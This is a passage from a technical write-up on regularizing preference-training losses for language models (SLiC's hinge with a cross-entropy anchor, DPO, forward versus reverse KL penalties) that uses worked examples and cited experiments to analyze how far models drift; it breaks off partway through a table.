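Under the logistic loss, only the anchor term stops the margin from growing, so the endpoint depends heavily on $\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ is small, each tenfold reduction in it adds about 2.3 nats to the margin. The forward KL divergence from $q$ rises from 0.19 nats at $\lambda = 1$ to 1.41 at $\lambda = 0.01$. With the hinge, the divergence is 0.12 nats for every positive $\lambda$ up to about 6, so the anchor's weight needs less precise tuning. The squared loss has nearly the same advantage, because it also has a finite target.

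Although $\lambda$ has little effect on the endpoint, it does affect how long training takes to get there. The anchor's pull is proportional to $\lambda$, so the third response recovers its lost probability about a hundred times more slowly at $\lambda = 0.01$ than at $\lambda = 1$. A short run with a very small $\lambda$ would end close to the result of training with the hinge loss alone.

The example also uses much larger probabilities than real responses have. Since $p^-$ can't be negative, $t$ can't exceed $q^-$, and the hinge can reach any finite target as long as $\lambda$ is at most $1/q^-$. For a response with a log-likelihood of −69 nats, $1/q^-$ is about $10^{30}$. With separate logits, the anchor term therefore barely resists the hinge on a realistic pair and mainly controls the probabilities of all the other responses.

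### One target text per prompt

Developers rarely have a full distribution of anchor texts for each prompt. If they have one human-written target text per prompt, $q = 1$ for that text and 0 for everything else. The anchor term then becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning, and its pull on the target, $\lambda(1 - p)$, reaches zero only when the model writes that exact text every time.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) describe a flaw in standard fine-tuning in *BRIO*. A summarization model with zero cross-entropy loss would give zero probability to every summary except the human-written one, although an article can have many good summaries.

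Suppose instead that the anchor text is the third response, so $q = (0, 0, 1)$. The combined loss then approaches its minimum as the third response's probability approaches 1 and the probabilities of $y^+$ and $y^-$ approach 0, with $y^+$ still $e$ times as likely as $y^-$. The model meets the target margin but almost never generates $y^+$ or $y^-$, an outcome that the full anchor distribution prevented in the previous example.

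Real training is less extreme because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. A model that sees one human-written summary for each of many thousands of posts can learn what such summaries are generally like, so the anchor term acts more like a pull towards their distribution. With too many passes over a small dataset, however, the model can memorize the targets instead. SLiC-HF took its anchor summaries from the 117,000 training examples already used for fine-tuning, and started from the checkpoint with the lowest perplexity on held-out text. More training on the same examples could therefore overfit, although the learning rate in the SLiC stage was only a hundredth of the one used in fine-tuning.

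Label smoothing reduces the problem by moving a small share of the target probability at each position to the other tokens in the vocabulary. If that share is 10%, the loss is lowest when the correct token has a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. Liu and colleagues describe label smoothing as widely used and effective, but it spreads the share evenly over tokens, regardless of which would make a good summary.

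### Anchoring on the better response

Many later papers use $y^+$ itself as the anchor text. *SimPO* (2024) and *SimPER* (2025) both write the SLiC loss this way:

$$\max(0,\ \delta - m) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

This is convenient for preference data that comes without separate demonstrations, but it changes what happens when a pair reaches its target. With a separate logit for each response, the anchor term changes the margin at a rate of $\lambda(q^+ - p^+ - q^- + p^-)$. At the point where the hinge reaches zero in the example above, $p = (0.366, 0.134, 0.5)$, the rate depends on the anchor:

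| Anchor | $q$ | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | $-0.33\lambda$ |
| An unrelated text (the third response) | (0, 0, 1) | $-0.23\lambda$ |
| The better response | (1, 0, 0) | $+0.77\lambda$ |

The first two anchors pull the margin back towards the target or below it, and the hinge loss becomes positive again if the margin falls below the target. An anchor on $y^+$ keeps widening the margin after the hinge loss reaches zero. Its gradient vanishes only when $y^+$ has a probability of 1, which a softmax with finite logits can't produce, so the full loss never saturates.

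If a prompt has only two possible responses, the probability of $y^+$ is $1/(1 + e^{-m})$, so the cross-entropy term is exactly $\lambda \log(1 + e^{-m})$, a logistic loss on the plain margin $m$. In the combined loss, the hinge pushes the margin up strongly until it reaches the target, and beyond that the logistic loss keeps pushing with a force that slowly fades. With more than two responses, the cross-entropy term compares $y^+$ with all the alternatives at once, so it keeps raising the probability of $y^+$ until every alternative has negligible probability.

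In this version, the target margin $\delta$ only marks the point where training on the pair slows down. The final margin depends on $\lambda$ and the length of training, as it does with DPO. But the anchor term directly raises the likelihood of $y^+$, whereas DPO can also widen the margin by making both responses less likely.

### When responses share parameters

The calculations so far assume that each response has its own logit. For responses that share parameters, Yuan and colleagues extend their analysis of gradient entanglement to losses with a cross-entropy term on $y^+$. With $u$ for the hinge's push and $\alpha$ for the step size, the changes in one step are

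$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+) \approx \alpha\big((u + \lambda)\|g^+\|^2 - u\langle g^+, g^-\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^-) \approx \alpha\big((u + \lambda)\langle g^+, g^-\rangle - u\|g^-\|^2\big)$$

The anchor term increases the weight on $g^+$ without changing the weight on $g^-$. This pushes up the likelihood of $y^+$, but it also pushes up the likelihood of $y^-$ when the two gradients point in similar directions. The table applies these formulas to the three gradient examples from the previous section, with $\lambda = 1$. Each cell gives the change in $y^+$ followed by the change in $y^-$, in units of $\alpha$.

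| Lengths of $g^+$ and $g^-$, cosine | Hinge alone | Hinge and anchor | Anchor alone, after the hinge reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1, 0.5 | +0.5, −0.5 | +1.5, 0.0 | +1.0, +0.5 |
| 1 and 2, 0.7 | −0.4, −2.6 | +0.6, −1.2 | +1.0, +1.4 |
| 2 and 1, 0.7 | +2.6, +0.4 | +6.6, +1.8 | +4.0, +1.4 |

In the second row, where the hinge alone makes both responses less likely, the anchor term reverses the fall in $y^+$, and any $\lambda$ above 0.4 would be enough to do this. However, $y^-$ falls less than half as much as it does with the hinge alone, and in the first row it stops falling altogether. For safety training, which often aims to make a harmful response rare, this side effect could matter more than the gain in $y^+$.

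The last column shows that an anchor on $y^+$ doesn't always keep widening the margin. In the second row, the anchor raises the log-probability of $y^-$ more than that of $y^+$, so the margin shrinks by 0.4 and the hinge soon becomes active again. This happens whenever $\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$ exceeds $\|g^+\|^2$, the same condition under which the hinge alone makes $y^+$ less likely. The full loss still doesn't saturate, but training then alternates between its two terms instead of steadily increasing the margin.

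If the anchor is a different text with gradient $g_a$, the cross-entropy term changes the log-likelihood of $y^+$ by $\alpha\lambda\langle g^+, g_a\rangle$. It helps keep $y^+$ likely only to the extent that the two texts have similar gradients. A human-written summary probably resembles both responses in some ways, such as grammar and topic, so the term is likely to raise the likelihood of $y^-$ as well.

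The likelihood of preferred summaries rose in Yuan and colleagues' SLiC run, which set both $\lambda$ and $\delta$ to 1. This agrees with the analysis for anchors on $y^+$. Three other losses with an explicit term on the preferred response also raised that likelihood. But Yuan and colleagues applied these losses to general instruction-following models without first fine-tuning them on the summarization data, so some of the rise may come from the models learning the dataset's style, as they would in ordinary fine-tuning.

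### Comparing the choices of target

In the SLiC-HF experiments, Zhao and colleagues compared human-written and best-sample anchors for pairs labeled by each of their two models. The figures are win rates against the human-written summaries, as judged by the ranking model:

| Model that labeled the pairs | Human-written anchor | Best-sample anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking model | 86.21% | 85.51% |
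| Reward model | 82.42% | 83.52% |

The human-written anchor scores 0.7 points higher in the first row and 1.1 points lower in the second. With about 6,000 validation posts, chance would often produce differences of this size. Average summary lengths differed by less than half a word. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the choice of anchor makes little difference and that the method works even where no human-written texts exist.

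The quality of the target matters far more when there is no hinge. Further fine-tuning on the preferred summaries from the human comparisons raised the win rate only from 45% to 51.65%. Fine-tuning on the best of eight samples raised it to 63.24% when the reward model chose the best sample, and slightly higher when the ranking model did. Preferred summaries were the weakest targets, probably because a summary can win a comparison just by being better than a poor alternative. Using the best samples as targets did not add to the gain from SLiC-HF, which suggests that the hinge already supplied most of the same information.

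When the anchor is the best sample, it is sometimes also $y^+$. In a knockout tournament of eight summaries, the winner is the better response in three of the seven pairs, and in those pairs the anchor can keep widening the margin. In the other four, the anchor is a third text that competes with both responses for probability. SLiC-HF did not include a run that always used $y^+$ as the anchor, so it doesn't show whether that loss, which many later papers use, would have performed as well. It also did not include a run without an anchor.

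SLiC-HF doesn't report the value of $\lambda$, which makes the comparison harder to interpret, because two anchors will perform alike if neither has much weight. The 2022 rule would give $\lambda = 1$ at SLiC-HF's learning rate of $10^{-5}$, but the paper doesn't say whether the researchers kept that rule.

Summary lengths also suggest that the anchor did not constrain the model tightly. The human-written summaries averaged 27 words and the fine-tuned model's averaged 24, but those from SLiC-HF-direct, with human-written anchors, averaged 41 even at its best checkpoint. The anchor term trains the model to continue and end the human-written summaries correctly, so it has less influence once the model starts a summary in a way that none of them do. Liu and colleagues describe a similar weakness in ordinary fine-tuning, where a model learns to predict the next word only after correct text and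 may do badly after its own mistakes.

*SimPO* provides evidence on anchors that always use $y^+$. The researchers trained four models on general chat data and tried $\lambda$ at 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 10 for the SLiC loss. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, which contains school-level math problems, and length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | GSM8K before | SLiC | DPO | AlpacaEval 2 before | SLiC | DPO |
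|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1 | 33.7 | 21.8 | 8.4 | 10.9 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 | 39.7 | 40.3 | 17.1 | 24.1 | 26.8 |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 | 48.8 | 38.7 | 6.2 | 12.3 | 18.2 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7 | 66.6 | 49.8 | 26.0 | 26.9 | 40.3 |

SLiC never lost more than about 2 points on math, while DPO lost nearly 19 in one case. But DPO had the higher chat score every time, by 13 points on Llama-3-Instruct. This pattern is consistent with the cross-entropy term holding the model closer to its starting point, which would preserve old abilities and limit new gains. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the term's effect, because the two losses also differ in shape and in whether they include a reference model. The scores also don't directly measure how far the model moved from its starting point.

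An anchor on $y^+$ is not always enough to protect math performance. RRHF, another loss in the same experiments, combines this kind of anchor with a zero-margin hinge on log-likelihoods averaged over tokens. Mistral-Base's GSM8K accuracy fell from 28.1 to 4.8 after training with RRHF, while the other three models each lost less than 3 points.

Developers have also added cross-entropy terms to other losses. Im and colleagues found that DPO alone lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's average score on seven reasoning and knowledge benchmarks by 2.80 points, while DPO with a supervised term raised it by 3.88. *GroupDPO* (2026) reports that training with several losses that compare groups of responses collapsed after initial gains unless the loss included a likelihood term on the preferred responses.

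### How much the original methods relied on the anchor

BRIO and the 2022 version of SLiC give different answers to this question. In BRIO, a model trained on the ranking loss alone could no longer write summaries, although it could still choose between summaries written by another model. Adding cross-entropy on the human-written summary preserved its ability to write. Liu and colleagues also varied the balance between the two terms on a dataset of news articles. If the ranking loss has a weight of 1, as in SLiC, their settings correspond to these values of $\lambda$:

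| Equivalent $\lambda$ | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 44.29 |
| 10 | 45.08 |
| 1 | 46.01 |
| 0.1 | 47.22 |
| 0.01 | 47.78 |
| 0.001 | 46.83 |

In BRIO, a small amount of cross-entropy was enough, and larger amounts reduced the gains from ranking. The values don't transfer directly to SLiC because BRIO's ranking loss is list-wise and adjusts for length. BRIO's results also vary more with $\lambda$ than those in the three-response example. That example assumes a full anchor distribution, whereas BRIO used one target text per article.

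In the 2022 paper's tests with a 500-million-parameter model, calibration kept about 85% of its gain without the cross-entropy term. The average ROUGE score improved by 4.06% with cross-entropy and by 3.48% with no regularizer. On the Reddit stories, ROUGE-1 was higher without the term (30.73) than with it (29.96). These tests measured summary quality after a fixed training recipe, and Zhao and colleagues did not report how far the models had moved from the fine-tuned one.

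The later rejection-sampling paper found similar win rates when it tested different values of $\lambda$. This is consistent with the cross-entropy term's weight having little effect on the final model, but the win rates may be similar only because the paper used the best checkpoint from each run.

### An assumption about where good policies lie

Agarwal and colleagues treat the anchor as a restriction on which policies training can reach. Penalizing the cross-entropy between a trusted policy and the trained one has much the same effect as excluding every policy whose cross-entropy exceeds some limit. This helps when the preference data covers few of the possible responses, because it rules out policies that mostly produce responses nobody has compared.

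The bound on the distance to the best policy holds only if the cross-entropy term does not rule that policy out. Using the term therefore assumes that the best policy lies near the reference model. In the three-response example, any distribution that meets the 1-nat target has a forward KL divergence of at least 0.12 nats from $q$. A limit below 0.12 nats would exclude every policy with the desired margin. Setting $\lambda$ above 6 has the same effect.

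The assumption is reasonable when the SFT model already writes good responses and only needs to choose between them more reliably. It is less reasonable when the SFT model rarely produces the behavior people want, since the anchor then limits the change needed to fit the preference data. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that shifting the anchor towards preferred responses can help, because the best policy is then more likely to remain within reach. Their experiments did not include an anchor term, so this advice is based only on theory.

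*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) also arrives at a supervised term, but as protection against a reward model whose errors are as harmful as the data allows. Its theoretical algorithm requires the developer to choose a baseline policy, so the paper also leaves open which responses the supervised term should favor.

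## Cross-entropy compared with an explicit KL penalty

The SLiC-HF paper presents cross-entropy on fixed texts as a substitute for the KL penalty in RLHF. The two are closely related if the texts are samples from the reference model, but cross-entropy then corresponds to forward KL, whereas the RLHF penalty is reverse KL. If the targets are human-written texts or preferred responses, the cross-entropy term pulls the model toward the distribution of those texts rather than the reference model's.

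### When cross-entropy equals forward KL

Let $P$ be the distribution of anchor texts for a prompt. Adding and subtracting $\log P(y \mid x)$ splits the average cross-entropy into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \text{KL}(P, \pi_\theta) + H(P)$$

The entropy $H(P) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[\log P(y \mid x)]$ doesn't depend on the model being trained, so cross-entropy and $\text{KL}(P, \pi_\theta)$ have the same gradient. If $P$ is the reference model, $\text{KL}(P, \pi_\theta)$ is the forward KL.

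In the three-response example from the first section, the reference model had probabilities (0.50, 0.49, 0.01), which give an entropy of 0.74 nats. The model that dropped response B has a cross-entropy of 2.31 nats on samples from that reference. The difference, 1.57 nats, is the forward KL in the earlier table.

The identity requires samples drawn from the reference model's own distribution. Beam search favors the most likely texts, and nucleus sampling cuts off improbable tokens, so texts from either method follow a different distribution.

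Human-written targets change the result more. When the anchor texts come from the reference model, the anchor's average gradient is zero at the start of training because the model already minimizes the term, but with human-written texts, the term can move the model from the first step. Suppose people wrote the three responses with probabilities (0.40, 0.30, 0.30). A model that fits this distribution exactly has a forward KL of 0.32 nats from the reference model and a reverse KL of 0.78, so the anchor term on its own would cause drift. This effect was probably small in SLiC-HF because the reference model had already been fine-tuned on the same human-written summaries. It could be much larger if the targets come from a stronger model.

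Preferred responses also differ from the reference model's samples, even when both responses in each pair come from that model. A response's share among the winners is $2\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ times its chance of beating another random sample, so its probability can at most double. More generally, if the judge is consistent and there are no ties, the best of $n$ samples has a reverse KL of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ from the reference model and a forward KL of $n - 1 - \log n$:

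| Anchor text | Reverse KL if fitted exactly | Forward KL if fitted exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Any reference sample | 0 | 0 |
| Better of two samples | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Best of eight samples | 1.20 | 4.92 |

SLiC-HF's best-sample anchor corresponds to the last row. Its forward KL is high because a model that always matches the best of eight responses almost never generates the ones the judge ranks lowest. This drift may well be desirable, but an anchor that causes it does not penalize distance from the reference model.

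### What each direction penalizes

Suppose training moves 1% of the probability to a single strange response that the reference model gives a probability of $10^{-20}$, and scales every other response by 0.99. The two divergences are

$$\text{Forward KL} \approx -\log 0.99 \approx 0.01$$

$$\text{Reverse KL} \approx 0.99 \log 0.99 + 0.01 \log \frac{0.01}{10^{-20}} \approx 0.40$$

The reference model's samples practically never include the strange response, so forward KL rises only because everything else has become 1% less likely. Reverse KL counts the response directly, at a cost that depends on how improbable it was before. The costs in nats for this and three other changes are:

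| Change | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of probability moves to a response at $10^{-20}$ | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 1% moves to a response at $10^{-40}$ | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 50% moves to a response at $10^{-20}$ | 0.69 | 22.3 |
| A response at 1% falls to $10^{-20}$ | 0.40 | 0.01 |

In the third row, the model writes the strange response half the time, but forward KL is only 0.69 nats. For the hundred-token text in the first section, which has a log-likelihood of −69 nats, an extra 0.69 nats would raise the cross-entropy by 1%. In the last row, which reverses the first, the model gives up a response that used to make up 1% of its output, and forward KL is the larger of the two.

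The gradients differ in the same way. If each response has its own logit, the cross-entropy regularizer on reference samples lowers the logit of the strange response in the first row by $0.01\lambda$ per unit of step size, while a reverse KL penalty with weight $\beta$ lowers it by $0.41\beta$.

The anchor therefore does more to keep the model from forgetting good text than to keep it from producing strange text. It is well suited to preventing likelihood displacement, but less suited to preventing reward hacking that relies on text the reference model would hardly ever write. Forward KL still limits such text, since a model with a forward KL of $K$ nats can give it a total probability of at most about $1 - e^{-K}$, however strange it is. At $K = 0.1$, the limit is 9.5%.

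### A penalty on the model's own samples

Tang and colleagues derive the link between reverse KL and the squared penalty on $\rho$, mentioned in the first section, by comparing gradients. Let $\ell(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, leaving out the prompt. The gradient of reverse KL is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\ell(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

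Differentiation also produces the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one.

Now draw two independent responses from the model in training, and let $\rho = \ell(y_1) - \ell(y_2)$. For a given pair of samples, the gradient of $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2$ is $\rho$ times $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2)$. Multiplying this out gives four products. The two that mix $y_1$ with $y_2$ average to zero, and the other two have the same form as the gradient above. The result is

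$$\nabla_\theta\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_2 \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2\right]$$

A reverse KL penalty thus acts like a squared penalty on $\rho$, averaged over pairs of the model's own samples. The average of $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2$ over these pairs is the variance of the log-ratio, which is zero only when the two models are identical.

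In the example where the model gives the strange response 1% of the time, about one in fifty pairs of the model's own samples includes it, and $\rho$ has a magnitude of about 41 nats in those pairs. A fixed dataset collected earlier would almost certainly not include it. Both responses in every dataset pair have become 1% less likely, so $\rho$ is still zero, and so is a squared penalty computed on the dataset. An anchor on reference samples does slightly better, because its loss rises by 0.01 nats.

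In the Gaussian counterexample from the first section, the reference model is a mixture of three Gaussians centered at −0.8, 0 and 0.8. The offline data come from three narrower Gaussians with randomly chosen centers, and the trained model is a copy of the reference shifted by a distance $c$. Both penalties are zero at $c = 0$, but the dataset penalty also has local minima at other shifts, some far from zero. Gradient descent that starts near one of these minima can stop there while the KL divergence is still large. The dataset penalty is small whenever the log-ratio is roughly equal at the data points, regardless of its value elsewhere. Such cases are easy to construct, since finding one took no more than five random draws.

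Preference training starts at the equivalent of $c = 0$, where the two penalties agree. In Tang and colleagues' language model experiments, the penalties were well correlated until the model had moved some distance from its starting point. The counterexample therefore matters most when training runs are long or regularization is weak.

### The 2022 comparison of regularizers

The only direct comparison of the two regularizers within SLiC comes from the 2022 paper by Zhao and colleagues. They trained PEGASUS-large, a summarization model with about 500 million parameters, on Reddit stories, chat dialogues and news articles from two sources. The three versions differed only in the regularizer; all used the rank loss on 15 beam search candidates, with the same learning rate and target margin.

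The table shows the average improvement in ROUGE over the fine-tuned model, followed by the same average recalculated without the Reddit stories.

| Regularizer | All four datasets | Without the Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.48% | 2.4% |
| Cross-entropy | 4.06% | 3.3% |
| Token-level KL | 4.09% | 3.1% |

The recalculation is needed because the published table gives identical Reddit scores for the runs with KL and with no regularizer: 30.73, 9.68 and 24.05 on the three ROUGE measures. Two training runs are very unlikely to match to two decimals on all three, so one row probably contains a copying error. The published average in each row is consistent with that row's printed scores, so the averages don't show which row is wrong.

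Without the Reddit stories, KL's tiny lead over cross-entropy reverses. The benefit of using a regularizer is more robust, at 0.7 to 0.9 points on the other three datasets. The earlier finding that cross-entropy did worse than no regularizer on the Reddit stories is also in doubt, because the duplicated scores may belong only to the KL run.

Other choices had effects at least as large. Tuning the learning rate and margin raised the gain with cross-entropy from 4.06% to 4.27%, an increase seven times the gap between cross-entropy and KL. In a separate test with the expected reward loss, starting from the checkpoint with the lowest perplexity instead of the one with the best ROUGE score raised the gain from 3.96% to 4.93%.

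The KL term in this experiment also differs from the RLHF penalty. It is reverse KL in direction, but Zhao and colleagues calculated it at each token of the human-written summary, so the preceding text was always human-written too. Their printed formula includes only the term for the token that actually appears in the summary:

$$\sum_t p_t \log \frac{p_t}{p_t^{\text{ft}}}$$

Here $p_t$ is the calibrated model's probability for that token and $p_t^{\text{ft}}$ is the fine-tuned model's. As written, this expression is lowest when $p_t$ falls to $1/e$, or about 37%, of $p_t^{\text{ft}}$, so minimizing it would make the human-written summary less likely. The paper describes the term as a distance between two probability distributions, so the code presumably summed over the whole vocabulary.

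Even the full sum omits most of the KL penalty for strange text. Suppose the response with a reference probability of $10^{-20}$ departs from ordinary text at a token with a reference probability of $10^{-4}$, and later tokens contribute the remaining factor of $10^{-16}$. If the trained model produces this response 1% of the time, the reverse KL is 0.40 nats, of which only 0.04 comes from the point of departure. The sum omits the other 0.36 nats because they come from later tokens, and the human-written summary doesn't contain the strange text that precedes those tokens.

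The experiment therefore compares two offline regularizers on the same texts and measures only ROUGE, not drift. The results support using either regularizer for summary quality, but they can't show that cross-entropy controls drift as well as the RLHF penalty does.

### A supervised term derived from worst-case rewards

A different argument for cross-entropy starts from errors in the reward model. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* looks for the policy that does best against the least favorable reward function that still fits the preference data:

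$$\max_\pi\, \min_r\ \Big\{ w\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y_0 \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y_0)\big] - w\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + L_D(r) \Big\}$$

The last term, $L_D(r)$, is the average logistic loss of the reward function on the observed comparisons, and $w$ sets how strongly the worst case counts. The inner minimization finds a reward function that fits the data reasonably well but gives the policy's responses the lowest possible reward relative to those of a baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$. If the data contain little information about a response, its reward can be very low without increasing $L_D$, so the policy gains nothing by choosing it.

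Three steps turn this into a practical loss:

1. Swap the order of the maximum and the minimum. This is valid if the set of reward functions is compact and the objective satisfies a form of convexity over that set.
2. For a given reward function, solve for the best policy. The solution is the same as in DPO's derivation, and it contributes $\beta \log Z(x)$.
3. Write the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The two terms with $Z(x)$ cancel.

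Up to a constant, the result is

$$w\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)\right] + \text{DPO loss}$$

The original objective in this derivation already contains a reverse KL penalty, which leads to the reference model in the DPO loss. The cross-entropy term comes from the worst-case reward and does not replace that penalty. According to the paper, $\beta$ in DPO changes only the weight of each pair's gradient, whereas the cross-entropy term can change the direction of the update.

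The paper's theorem requires that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward lies between 0 and $R$ and belongs to the set of reward functions considered. The data must also cover the policy $\pi$ used for comparison, as measured by a finite coefficient $C$. With $N$ pairs and suitable values of $w$ and $\beta$, the trained policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies, with high probability,

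$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{\sqrt{6}\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota + 4\,\text{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})}{4\sqrt{N}}$$

where $J$ is the average true reward and $\iota$ grows slowly with the complexity of the set of reward functions. What matters is that the data need to cover only the policy $\pi$, not every policy the model could reach. The trained policy will be nearly as good as any well-covered policy once there are enough data, even if the dataset contains nothing about many bad responses.

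The bound is too loose to predict the results of training runs. With $R = 5$, $C = 1$ and $\iota = 1$, it falls below 5, the largest possible gap, only after about 30 million pairs. The theorem also limits the loss of true reward, not drift. Its recommended $w$ and $\beta$ each shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$ as the number of pairs $N$ grows, so the weight on the supervised term falls roughly as $1/N$.

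The result doesn't directly cover the original SLiC loss, for two reasons. The first is that SLiC uses a hinge instead of the logistic loss. The three steps above would still work, because both losses are convex in the reward, and would give a log-ratio hinge plus a supervised term. But the proof of the bound relies on the logistic loss being the negative log-likelihood of the preferences under the Bradley-Terry model, which is not true of the hinge.

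The second reason is that SLiC's hinge has no reference model, while the third step adds one to the loss. That step would produce the plain margin only if the reference model gave every possible response the same probability. The KL penalty would then favor high entropy instead of closeness to the SFT model.

The paper's experiments used preferred responses as the baseline. GPT-4 favored the combined loss over plain DPO on 56% of 150 test prompts for one model and 54% for another. With so few prompts, chance could easily produce differences of this size.

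### KL and supervised anchors in fine-tuning

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of anchor at several strengths, using fine-tuning on demonstrations rather than preference pairs. The paper's main loss weights each demonstration by the probability the model already gives it, so training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data and the model can drift far from its starting point.

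One experiment compared two anchors, cross-entropy on the demonstrations and a token-level KL divergence from the base model, at weights from 0.01 to 10. The KL anchor was consistently better, and its accuracy on both math and medical questions was stable across these weights. With cross-entropy, math accuracy fell from 27.5% at a weight of 0.01 to 16.8% at a weight of 10, while medical accuracy varied irregularly between 34% and 37%.

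Math accuracy fell because increasing the supervised weight turned the combined loss back into ordinary fine-tuning. With 10,000 training examples, ordinary fine-tuning reached 16.7%, while the weighted loss alone reached 27.8%. A very large KL weight would hold the model at the base model's 12.6%, so accuracy can't stay stable at all KL weights. In another of the paper's experiments, on medical questions, a KL weight of about 0.1 worked best, and much smaller or larger values did worse.

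Both anchors use text from the same demonstrations, and the KL is forward. They differ mainly in their targets. At each position, the supervised anchor raises the probability of the one token in the demonstration, while the KL anchor keeps the base model's probabilities for the entire vocabulary. For SLiC, the comparison is closer to one between human-written and reference-model targets than one between forward and reverse KL.

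Zhu and colleagues compared forward and reverse KL separately on medical questions, and forward KL gave better results. But both versions used the demonstration text, whereas RLHF averages reverse KL over the model's own samples.

Whether a KL anchor helps also depends on the main loss. These are average accuracies on three medical tests for LLaMA-2-7B, which scored 31.4% before training on 10,000 examples:

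| Main loss | Without KL | With KL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 31.0% |
| Probability-weighted fine-tuning | 29.2% | 42.0% |

The KL term improved results for the loss that caused severe drift, but it canceled the gain from ordinary fine-tuning. Likewise, a hinge loss that stops updating the model at a nearby target may need less regularization than a loss that continues to update it.

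The KL anchor raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes, because the base model had to stay loaded, and training took 24% longer than ordinary fine-tuning. A version that trained only small added matrices and shared the base weights needed 41 gigabytes and reached 39.5% accuracy. These measurements support SLiC-HF's practical argument for cross-entropy, although an estimate of forward KL from texts sampled before training would be noisier than a comparison over the full vocabulary.

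### When other models wrote the responses

The supervised term's guarantee assumes a baseline policy that the data cover. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption often fails in practice and that DPO with a supervised term then loses its guarantee. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities a developer can't obtain.

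That objection may be too strong when the baseline is the distribution of preferred responses. A developer can estimate the cross-entropy from the responses in the dataset without knowing their probabilities, although the theorem assumes an exact average. The guarantee also requires a convex set of reward functions, which is hard to justify for a neural network.

Barla and colleagues propose a different safeguard. They divide the preference data into parts, train a separate DPO-style model on each, and generate text using the lowest probability that any model assigns to each response, after a correction for each prompt. If one model assigns a strange response a probability of 1% and another assigns it $10^{-20}$, the combined probability is close to $10^{-20}$. This directly suppresses text that is likely under only some of the models, which is the case where forward KL is weakest.

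They compared this method with DPO plus a supervised term and with $\chi^2$PO, which strengthens DPO's penalty on distance from the reference model by adding a chi-squared divergence. All three trained on UltraFeedback. The table shows win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, using each method's best epoch:

| Model | DPO with supervised term | $\chi^2$PO | Combined models |
|---|---|---|---|
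| Llama-3-8B | 69.7% | 70.7% | 76.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points. The stronger KL penalty clearly beat the cross-entropy term on Mistral, while the two were about equal on Llama. None of the methods used a hinge loss. The results come from each method's best epoch, so they don't show how quickly it deteriorated afterwards.

The theory behind the combined models is also far from practice. It covers only the logistic loss and a finite table of prompts and responses, and its bound grows with the number of possible responses. For the $10^{141}$ possible 30-token responses in the earlier example, the theorem requires more than 2,000 separate models, but two or three worked best in the experiments. Barla and colleagues regard losses with a bounded target, such as IPO, as heuristics that can work well but have no proof against overoptimization,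 and the same is true of the hinge loss.

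## Measured drift under hinge, logistic and squared losses

Two papers from 2024 measured how far models drift under hinge, logistic and squared losses. Both tested the log-ratio hinge without an anchor term, and in both it behaved more like DPO than the theory predicts. For the original SLiC loss, the evidence is indirect, mainly output lengths and win rates.

| Experiment | Hinge | Anchor term | Evidence about drift |
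|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Log-ratio | No | KL divergence |
| *Scaling Laws* | Log-ratio | No | KL divergence |
| Agarwal and colleagues | None | No | Margins and log-likelihoods |
| Zhao and colleagues (SLiC-HF) | Plain | Yes | Output length |
| Liu and colleagues | Plain and log-ratio | In one test | Gap between reward models and a separate judge |

### Six losses, one judge

Tang and colleagues trained T5 models to summarize Reddit posts. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger model replaced human judges. This 11-billion-parameter model relabeled all the training pairs. The researchers swept $\beta$ for each loss and trained for 20,000 steps, testing a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. The judge compared each checkpoint's summaries of 256 posts with those of a strong baseline trained against the same judge.

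The comparison covered six losses: logistic, hinge, squared, squared hinge, exponential and Savage. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses have gradients that never reach zero.

Under every loss, the win rate first rose with KL divergence and then fell. The curves looked alike, with similar peaks at about the same KL, so no loss gave clearly better quality for a given amount of drift. The losses differed in the $\beta$ they needed to get there and in how much they drifted when $\beta$ was large:

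| Loss | Best $\beta$ | Target at that $\beta$ | KL at large $\beta$ |
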